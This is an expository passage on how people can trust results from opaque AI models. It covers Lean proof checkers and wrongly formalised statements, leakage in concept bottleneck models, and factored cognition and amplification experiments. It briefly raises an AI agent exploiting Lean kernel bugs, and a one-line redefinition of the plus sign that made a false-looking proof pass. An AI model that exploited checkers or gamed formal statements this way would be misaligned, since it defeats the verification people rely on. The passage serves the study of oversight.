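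Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision from Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche accepts only proofs that make sense in set theory, as long as set theory is consistent. To guard against faults in Lean's compiler or runtime, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same method.

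Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so nobody has to take Claude's word for it. People still rely on that kernel, the compilers and the consistency of set theory, but they don't need to understand Claude. This is true even though an opaque model wrote the checker that tests an opaque model's proof, which at first seems to be what the regress argument predicts.

The known bugs require deliberately constructed inputs, so an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger one. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to. That is reassuring about current agents, but trust in a proof shouldn't have to depend on the agent's good behaviour.

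### Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?

Even a perfect kernel cannot detect that somebody has formalised the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a plausible Lean version that uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. People would eventually notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Accidentally making a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since the kernel will then accept a proof of something less interesting.

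A dishonest author could also change the meaning of familiar symbols. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, used one line to make the plus sign multiply numbers and a second to prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The official tools did not flag this at the time. The kernel checked the proof correctly, because 1 × 0 is 0. This is why the volunteers checking Alpöge's proof stated the hypothesis in a separate file and imported only Mathlib.

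It also helped them that other people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes the project that included it. The statement says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Even a statement this short can need an expert reader. The exception for 1 looks odd because the function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires functions to return a value for every input.

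Other statements take much longer to read. According to Buzzard, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest of them. A formal proof can also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state that theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed so.

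The regress argument partly applies here. If an opaque model writes both the proof and the definitions, someone must still judge the definitions after the proof is checked, and that may be difficult. But reading 5,600 lines of definitions is still much easier than following the whole proof.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, the theorem that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians normally expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can read through and verify it, but nobody had done this for the whole proof. He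 concluded that belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that computers work, and that accepting it therefore changed what counts as a proof.

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs and later just reports that he has verified results whose proofs are too long to print. Other Martians start accepting "Simon says" as a justification. Claude would be in Simon's position if it had merely announced that the Riemann hypothesis was true. With a Lean proof, people rely instead on a collection of small programs that others can inspect and rewrite.

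Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that relying on a computer does not have to make mathematical knowledge empirical. Someone who works through a long proof on paper also relies on eyesight and memory, but these only give access to the proof and do not justify the theorem. Burge thought people could likewise gain non-empirical knowledge of a theorem from another person or a machine.

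The philosophers' disagreement matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem, since both allow that people can have good reason to believe a theorem whose proof they have not surveyed. But surveying a proof also helps people understand why the theorem is true, and the kernel's acceptance of a proof does not provide that understanding. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. Rubinstein has begun a guide in ordinary mathematical language, written with several AI models. By 22 November it was 265 pages long, but its argument still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

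### Why most judgments cannot work this way

People can trust a formal proof without understanding it because each step has an exact meaning and the checker is simple enough for other people to write their own. The checker also tests every step, so an author can't hide a bad one among a million good ones. Finally, a valid step from true premises always leads to a true conclusion, however long the proof gets.

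The ministry's question about school meals has almost none of this. Researchers can disagree about what "attendance" should include, and no short program can decide whether a study has ruled out other explanations. The steps in the argument also usually make a conclusion more likely instead of guaranteeing it, so doubt builds up, as errors did over the ministry's 20 questions. Even a checker that judges every step correctly cannot make the conclusion of such an argument certain.

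Part of the method can still be used for some judgments. Engineers can prove that a program meets a specification, although somebody must decide whether the specification describes what users want. Developers can also use proof checkers to label the steps on which they train other models. The ministry could use Lean to confirm that the 8% rise follows arithmetically from the attendance figures, but it would need other evidence that free meals caused the rise.

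## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model splits a classification into smaller judgments about named concepts, such as whether a bone spur or a hooked beak is present. It scores each concept and computes its answer from those scores alone. These concepts lack the exact meaning that lets a small program check every step of a Lean proof, but a radiologist or a birdwatcher can usually recognise them.

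### From X-ray to concepts to grade

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. One of their two examples used 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had graded each knee for arthritis severity, on a scale that Koh and colleagues simplified to 0 to 3. The radiologists had also graded ten signs that doctors use to judge severity, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

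The model has two parts. The *encoder*, g, takes an X-ray x and produces ten scores, ĉ₁ to ĉ₁₀, one for each sign. The *predictor*, f, takes the ten scores and produces a severity grade ŷ:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The predictor never receives the X-ray itself, so all the information it uses about the knee has to pass through the bottleneck of the ten scores.

Training minimises two kinds of error. The task loss measures how far ŷ is from the radiologists' severity grade, and the concept loss measures how far the scores are from the radiologists' grades for the ten signs. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

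- **Independent.** The encoder learns to match the radiologists' grades for the signs. Separately, the predictor learns to get from the radiologists' own grades to the severity. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential.** The encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, mistakes included.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn at once, by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no reason to respect the names of its scores.

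The split reduced the joint model's accuracy little, if at all. On the knees, its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. The other example used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. There the joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for the independent model.

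### What people can check, and what they can correct

Most of what remains opaque is in the encoder. In the bird classifier, the predictor is a single layer of weights, so anyone can read how much "black wing" counts towards "crow". The encoder is a deep network, and nobody can say why it scored a particular wing as black.

The regress argument would stop there, but people can look at the bird. Someone who cannot tell two species of sparrow apart can often see what colour a wing is, so they can check sub-judgments where they could not check the whole. They can also test the encoder's scores against labelled photographs, concept by concept. In Koh and colleagues' test, the independent model got about 3.4% of its concept scores wrong. If those errors were independent, it would get all 112 right for only about 2% of birds:

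0.966¹¹² ≈ 0.02

Yet it named the right species 76% of the time. A weighted sum of 112 scores can still give the right answer when several scores are wrong, so this rule is much less sensitive to individual mistakes than one that requires every answer to be yes.

The second gain is that a person can correct the model's concept scores, which researchers call a *concept intervention*. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that score and have the predictor compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two signs reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independent model started slightly behind the others but was the most accurate once all ten signs had been corrected. This makes sense because its predictor had learned from true values,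 which are what corrections supply.

In one model, which Koh and colleagues had trained jointly with λ at only 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values slightly *increased* the error. The predictor had evidently learned to use the scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

### How a score can carry more than its name

Researchers call this *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it using mutual information. I(A;B) is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if A tells you nothing about B. Write Cᵢ for the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ for the model's score and Y for the correct final answer. A score can leak in two ways:

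- I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ): the score for one concept reveals more about *another concept* than the true value would.
- I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y): the score for a concept reveals more about *the final answer* than the true value would.

Some overlap between concept scores is normal, and only overlap beyond that counts as leakage. Birds with webbed feet tend to have certain beaks, so a score that reflects only the feet still helps predict the beak.

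Parisini and colleagues illustrate it with a task that has two concepts and the rule y = c₁ OR c₂. Suppose a clinic refers patients who have a bone spur (c₁), a narrow joint space (c₂), or both, and that each sign is present in half of patients, independently of the other. A *hard* bottleneck rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, while a *soft* one passes on the raw score. An encoder that leaks might score bone spurs like this:

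| Bone spur (c₁) | Narrow space (c₂) | Refer (y) | Hard score for c₁ | Soft score for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "spur", the soft score is always right. But among patients without a spur, it also shows who has a narrow joint space. The true value of c₁ provides 0.31 bits of information about the referral and none about c₂. The soft score provides 0.81 bits about the referral, which fully determines it, and 0.5 bits about c₂.

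A predictor could now ignore the joint space score and refer everyone whose spur score is above 0.25. It would make no mistakes as long as nobody corrected the scores. But if a patient has a narrow joint space and no spur, a doctor who replaces the spur score of 0.4 with the true value, 0, turns a correct referral into a wrong refusal. Entering a 1 for the narrow joint space does not help, because the predictor doesn't use that score.

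When Parisini and colleagues trained models on this task, the hard model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, except in some uncertain cases. A soft model with λ = 1 had about the same concept accuracy, but its scores also varied with the other concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, the scores for concept 1 followed the final answer more closely than they followed concept 1.

### Three early warnings

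Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the knee models by narrowing the bottleneck to a single concept. A predictor given a sign's true value had a typical error of between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, depending on the sign. The joint models should have done no better if their bottleneck carried only that sign, but their errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as good as the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten signs. A single number is enough to encode a severity grade, and that is probably roughly what the encoder put there. The independent models' errors were much closer to those of the predictors given true values.

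Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to estimate which pixels affected a score. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not seem to depend on the leg. They warn that the mapping methods may not suit these models, so the maps are weaker evidence than the single-concept test.

Joint training is not the only cause, because the problem also occurs in sequential training, where the encoder finishes learning before the task is introduced. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained an encoder to answer "is this a 4?" and "is this a 5?" about images of handwritten digits, after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The true answer was always "no", so it could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A predictor trained on the encoder's soft scores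 still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing, because the scores reflect how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5, and some digits look more like them than others do.

In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three concepts were present, but the model was given only two of them. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A model using only the true values of the two concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the missing one. Adding an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept didn't reliably help, because the unit often learned something else.

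The obvious remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to 0 or 1, making it "hard" rather than "soft". In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft scores gave high accuracy on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer, and hard scores lowered it to about 50%. Marton Havasi and colleagues also proposed hard bottlenecks in 2022, along with a version that models how concepts depend on one another. They pointed out that leakage arises when the concepts do not fully determine the answer, which is usually the case in practice.

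Hard scores have limits too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. Each concept marks which side of an arbitrary line an image falls on, and enough such lines can locate the image quite well. So a predictor can do well with hard scores even on concepts that would mean nothing to an expert.

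### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for containing enough information to recover its concept, but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, the part of the model that represents "black wing" could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective.

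They propose a third loss, which penalises any information a score carries about the input beyond its concept. In practice, this pulls the score towards a fixed target, such as +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else is in the picture. The fixed targets also make corrections clearer, because a person's "yes" corresponds to a set number. In Koh and colleagues' joint and sequential bird models, a "yes" had no natural numerical equivalent, so the software inserted a value near the top of the score's range in training. If the score also carries other information, inserting a new number changes that information too.

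Other researchers have tried to measure leakage in trained models. For their main measure, Parisini and colleagues take the information a score provides about the answer, subtract what the true concept provides, and divide by the total uncertainty about the answer. A companion measure does the same for pairs of concepts. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows all the true concepts. They train one program to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then compare how much uncertainty remains in each program's predictions. They tested this mostly on synthetic data, where the estimates usually tracked the amount of leakage they had added, although a few were negative, which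 the true value cannot be.

These measures are useful because ordinary test scores can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the final answers. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the model with λ at 0.1 still got every final answer right, but the other model's accuracy fell to about 33%.

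They also found that a simple predictor can make leakage worse. Designers like single-layer predictors because people can read the weights. But if the true rule is too complicated for a single layer, the encoder tends to compute the missing part and include the result in the scores. Seven of nine kinds of model leaked more when the predictor was too simple for the task. People who read the weights are then misled about how the model decides.

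### The case for letting some information through

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. The argument starts from *completeness*. A set of concepts is complete for a task if the input adds almost no information about the answer once the concepts are known (I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0). Few real sets are complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. A model without a concept for scales will do badly at recognising reptiles if it uses only the concepts it has.

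Most people would not accept a large loss of accuracy in return for a cleaner explanation. So, the argument goes, the missing information has to reach the predictor somehow, and the sensible aim is to let it through without spoiling corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The model carries along what the input says about the answer and the concepts leave out.
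- **Localisation.** What the model knows about each concept sits in the part that a correction changes, separate from the rest.

The proposed training method adds another loss, L_int, which is the error on the final answer when every concept score is replaced by its true value. This trains the predictor to use true values. Since those values already supply the named concepts, the loss encourages the encoder to use its other capacity for whatever information is missing. Under some assumptions, minimising L_int mathematically guarantees sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga also expects localisation, though the loss doesn't guarantee it, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and reading a concept from where the trainer puts it is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

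The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. The leaky model had 22 concept units and 500 free units that could encode any information. An independently trained model had only the 22 concepts.

| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts + 500 free units |
|---|---|---|
| Right species, no corrections | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The leaky model was far more accurate than the other model, and its concept scores were about as good. It also improved with corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the other model was with all 22 concepts corrected. Without L_int, corrections had almost no effect on a model with 500 free units.

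Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the leaky and concepts-only predictors used the concepts. For each species, the two predictors shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Two copies of the concepts-only model, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the concepts-only model interpretable would not say the same of the leaky one. The leaky model's explanation is partial but still useful. When the set of concepts is incomplete, the concepts-only model's explanation is also partial, and its accuracy is much lower.

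This is a good argument for using the leaky model to identify birds, but a weaker one for assurance. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26 extra percentage points must have come from information that nobody has named. A birdwatcher who confirms all 22 concepts has checked only part of the basis for the answer and cannot check the rest. The concepts-only model is wrong more often, but its concepts and weights fully explain each error.

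Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that, so it may learn to encode information about spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects the score would then also change that information, which could alter the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the correction and harm the patient. Parisini and colleagues conclude that this kind of model does not suit a task if the concepts are incomplete and no others are available. Espinosa Zarlenga would answer that the information about spread should go into separate units, where the doctor's correction can't change it.

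### When a true correction makes the answer worse

Separate units may not be enough to ensure that corrections help. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency arbitrarily closely, yet still get much worse when someone corrects it.

The proof uses one labelled concept, C, and one unlabelled factor, U. Each is 0 or 1, and the right answer is Y = C + bU, where b is some number above 1, here 10. The free unit stores whether U equals the model's *score* for C, rather than U itself. The predictor can then work out U by combining the score with the free unit.

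Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, so the right answer is 1. The model scores C as 0, which matches U, so the free unit records "same". The predictor infers that U is 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects C to 1, the error grows to 10, because the free unit still records "same" and the predictor infers that U is 1 and outputs 11.

No one would build a model like this on purpose, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces one. It also allows sufficiency to fail by a small amount, which shrinks as the model's mistakes about C become rarer. The theorem gives a concrete example of a caveat Espinosa Zarlenga had already written in June: no property of the scores alone could guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the predictor.

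Verghese and colleagues tested how common the problem is. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained models with free units on each. They then corrected the 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and tracked the average loss over the test birds. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss in models without special training and lowered it slightly in models trained with L_int. Even with L_int, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one point where the loss was higher than with no corrections.

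People rarely correct 50 concepts, so real users would stop at these intermediate points. Verghese and colleagues added another loss term that penalises any rise in error when one more concept is corrected. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst rise in error fell by about 93%, while accuracy stayed at around 78%.

The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every rise, however small, and each order has 49 chances to produce one. The worst rises were small on average even before the new loss. But these are averages over many birds, and a correction that helps on average can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for a particular bird. This matters in radiology, where each decision concerns a particular patient.

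### What it means to pass the correction test

Espinosa Zarlenga treats a good response to corrections as a practical test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. Such a response shows, as accuracy alone can't, that the predictor reacts to a concept's true value roughly as it should. The model that Parisini and colleagues trained on the shapes with λ = 0.01 looked perfect until they corrected its concepts.

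Parisini and colleagues say that a bad response to corrected concepts is a sure sign of leakage, but that a good response does not rule it out. The first claim may be too strong when only some concepts are corrected. Changing one concept but not a related one can give the predictor a combination that was absent from its training data, such as a duck's bill on a bird without webbed feet, and it may then fail even if nothing leaked.

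Correcting a concept can also improve a model's answer for the wrong reason. *Concept embedding models* represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Training includes random corrections, so the encoder can learn to put better clues about the final answer into whichever list the true value will select. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this in two of the five datasets they tested. When this happens, the correction improves the answer partly by selecting the list with better clues, rather than by giving the predictor information about the concept.

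One of Espinosa Zarlenga's own results supports this. An otherwise ordinary network, trained with L_int but with no loss that pushed its neurons to predict concepts, also responded well to corrections. The neurons chosen to receive the corrections tracked the concepts to some extent, but their average AUC was 81%, far below the 94% of models that had learned concepts directly. So the network could use a person's correction to "black wing" properly even though its own score for "black wing" was much less reliable. The correction test examines only how the predictor treats true values, so labelled examples are still needed to check whether the encoder's scores are accurate.

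Those examples also have to resemble the inputs the model will be used on. Koh and colleagues tested this by cutting the birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each species had the same kind of background throughout training, but they shuffled the backgrounds for the test, so a cuckoo that had always been on a forest path might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network named the wrong species 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models still did so between 48% and 50% of the time. The bottleneck helped because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the encoder had been trained on that concept against many backgrounds. But the bottleneck models also got about 7% of the concepts wrong, roughly double the rate on the normal photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that the bottleneck might not help with a different set of concepts or a different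 change to the inputs.

Leakage may do the most damage in such cases, where corrections matter most. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can badly weaken a model's response to corrections when inputs change, citing earlier joint work on "leakage poisoning", but the June paper leaves safety concerns of this kind aside. In the model with 500 free units, for example, a person can correct all 22 concepts for a strange photograph, but the predictor will still receive 500 numbers that the encoder computed from it. Nobody can correct those numbers, because nobody knows what they stand for.

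If a model has no free units, a person who sets every concept by hand doesn't have to trust the encoder. The answer then depends only on the person's observations and on the predictor, which for the birds is one readable table of weights. It would be the same even if the photograph were blurred or of a kind the encoder had never seen. The person still has to trust that the concepts go with the same species as before, which would fail for a bird whose species wasn't among the original 200. They also have to enter 112 concepts correctly, and could probably identify the bird with a field guide instead.

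## Answering a large question through many small ones

The bird classifier applies the same 112 questions to every photograph. Birdwatchers already know which features distinguish species, but nobody has such a list for a question like "which of these two transit systems should the city build?" Someone has to think of the smaller questions each time. The research lab Ought used the term *factored cognition* for breaking a hard task into many small, mostly independent ones. According to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, people need to do this before they can easily supervise a language model's reasoning.

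"Independent" here means a worker can answer a small question with very little context. Someone who solves one part of a physics problem should not need to see the whole problem or even know it is about physics.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketch how a person might split the transit question by asking which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost then splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction splits into finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. A worker can look up what another city paid for its tram line without knowing why anyone is asking. But someone has to decide how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years, so the rule for combining the answers is partly a value judgment.

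### Humans consulting humans

Paul Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* takes the idea to its limit. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. When Hugh asks it a question, he is effectively consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the tree of copies it describes.

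The hope is that every worker in the tree is an ordinary, careful person doing a short task. People know roughly how such workers behave and can read the messages the workers pass to one another. If a large enough tree could answer questions that no single person could, it would be powerful and still be made of parts that people have reason to trust.

Christiano was unsure whether a version people could build would keep both advantages. A system that predicts Hugh's answers can't be more capable than the predictor inside it, and might be less capable. It may also stop reflecting Hugh's judgment. If Hugh is more guarded about the answers he receives, the system is more likely to serve his interests but can do less.

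### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can employ millions of copies of Hugh. Christiano and colleagues' method, *iterated amplification*, gradually trains a model to give the answers that such a tree would give. It starts with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X:

1. H receives a question, asks X a few sub-questions, and combines X's answers into an answer to the original.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's part, which is choosing sub-questions and combining answers. This saves human time.
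3. The second model and X together answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the same answers by itself, without asking any sub-questions.

This process repeats. X's answers are useless at first, but H can answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to answer those. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next.

One of the five tasks in the experiment was like tracking a card in a 64-card deck through repeated shuffles that each rearrange the positions in the same way. You can find where a card ends up after 32 shuffles by asking where it is after 16, then asking where a card starting from that position ends up after 16 more. Once X can answer questions about 16 shuffles, it can help answer questions about 32.

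X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a short program did the splitting in place of a human expert, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

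The fourth step makes the reasoning opaque again. The finished model takes in a question and produces an answer, and the tree only supplied its training data. Christiano and colleagues expect that the model may solve problems quite differently from the person who split them, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But it is a serious loss for assurance, because a city official could have checked the tree to see which tram lines the cost estimate came from, and the trained model has no such record.

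The official could run the tree on a random sample of questions and compare its answers with the model's. This would measure how often the two disagree on typical questions, but it might not detect a model that behaves differently on rare ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which, as an extra safeguard, a human who can consult the model also inspects it whenever it changes. That inspection requires a way to find out what a network is doing, which people lacked in the first place.

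The alternative is to keep using the tree itself, which takes more resources but leaves the sub-questions and their answers available to check. The experiments below all do this in some form.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

Ought first wanted to know whether people could work this way. From September to November 2018, it asked volunteer programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay, as Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. A simple example is counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to work on the shared notes and code before a new player took over. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

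The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players. An early version of its program contained an error in a single line, and none of the later players found it in their ten-minute shifts. One participant recalled sometimes spending the whole shift reading ten pages of notes. Progress was much easier when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

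Goldhaber and Evans conclude only tentatively that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. The volunteers were spread thinly over the puzzles, and only 25 had chains of more than five people. The relay also differed from Hugh's tree, because players received a growing set of notes from earlier players instead of one small question. Mosaic, another Ought program already in development when the relay began, arranged the work as a tree and showed each person only one part of it.

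### Judging film reviews from short quotes

Ought (2020) then moved from solving problems to checking arguments. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them, some true and some false. They supported each claim with smaller claims and short quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes that counted against the claims. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

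When judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, 11 of 49 claims passed and 10 of those were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. These figures are flattering, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Under another plausible rule, only 60% of the claims that passed were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

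The mistakes were more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like school pupils, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their real age, such as one character's college degree, were scattered through the review, and no short quote could convey them. Ought found nine false claims that passed under one version of the rule. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing, which is the omission problem from the ministry's report on school meals.

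### Summaries of summaries

Book summaries suit a tree better, because software can split the text without understanding it. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3, which could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into sections. The model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, because a passage from chapter 20 may make little sense without chapter 19.

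People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between the model's attempts. They could judge a summary of summaries by comparing it with the summaries it was based on, without reading the book. Each training example would have cost over 50 times as much if people had first read the entire book.

About 5% of the books got a summary as good as one written by a person. The other summaries were usually sensible but often left out important details or missed the broader context. The best machine summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* starts with him winning the presidency, while the human one starts with his youth in Hawaii and describes the strain politics put on his marriage.

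Wu and colleagues point out that a reader can trace a fact in the final summary back through the tree of summaries to the original passage. This gives the reader a practical way to catch invented facts. It works less well for a missing theme, because a reader who doesn't know the theme matters has nothing to trace.

### Keeping the small questions apart

By 2023 language models could do the splitting too, at least for short factual questions. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether splitting also made a model's stated reasoning more *faithful*, meaning closer to the computation that produced its answer. They gave an early Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three methods. In the first, the model wrote ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In the second, it wrote sub-questions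 and answered them one after another in the same text. In the third, a fresh copy of the model answered each sub-question without seeing the original question.

For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one copy of the model was asked when The Shins formed and another when Paramore did. A final call included the original question and both dates.

The researchers tested faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they put a mistake into the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. If an answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

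| | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion, in percentage points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing sub-questions was enough to make the model rely much more on what it had written. But it became harder to mislead with a user's suggestion only when separate copies answered the sub-questions. When the model worked through them in one text, it was even easier to mislead than when it reasoned normally. Separation probably helps because a copy given only "When did Paramore form?" has no information about which answer the user prefers. The final call does include that information, which may partly explain why the suggestion still had some effect.

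Separation also lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the copies had no way to get clarification. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model and did not measure its real reasoning directly. Anyone can check the answer "2004" by looking up when a band formed, though the computation that produced it was as opaque as before.

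People can also improve a split by finding out where it fails. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert et al., 2023) describes a way to do this for questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a trivial split, compares the results with known answers, and uses a program that displays every intermediate step to find the one that went wrong. The developer then splits or rewrites that step and tries again. In this method, supervision means checking the individual steps, and the developer, not the model, designs most of the split.

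These experiments are all out of date as measures of what AI can do. Current models can read a whole book at once and would find most of the relay puzzles easy. The problems of missing evidence and lost context are less dated, because they come from limits on what the workers are allowed to see.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a far larger experiment in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Leading models that tried to write out all the moves themselves usually failed once there were more than five or six disks.

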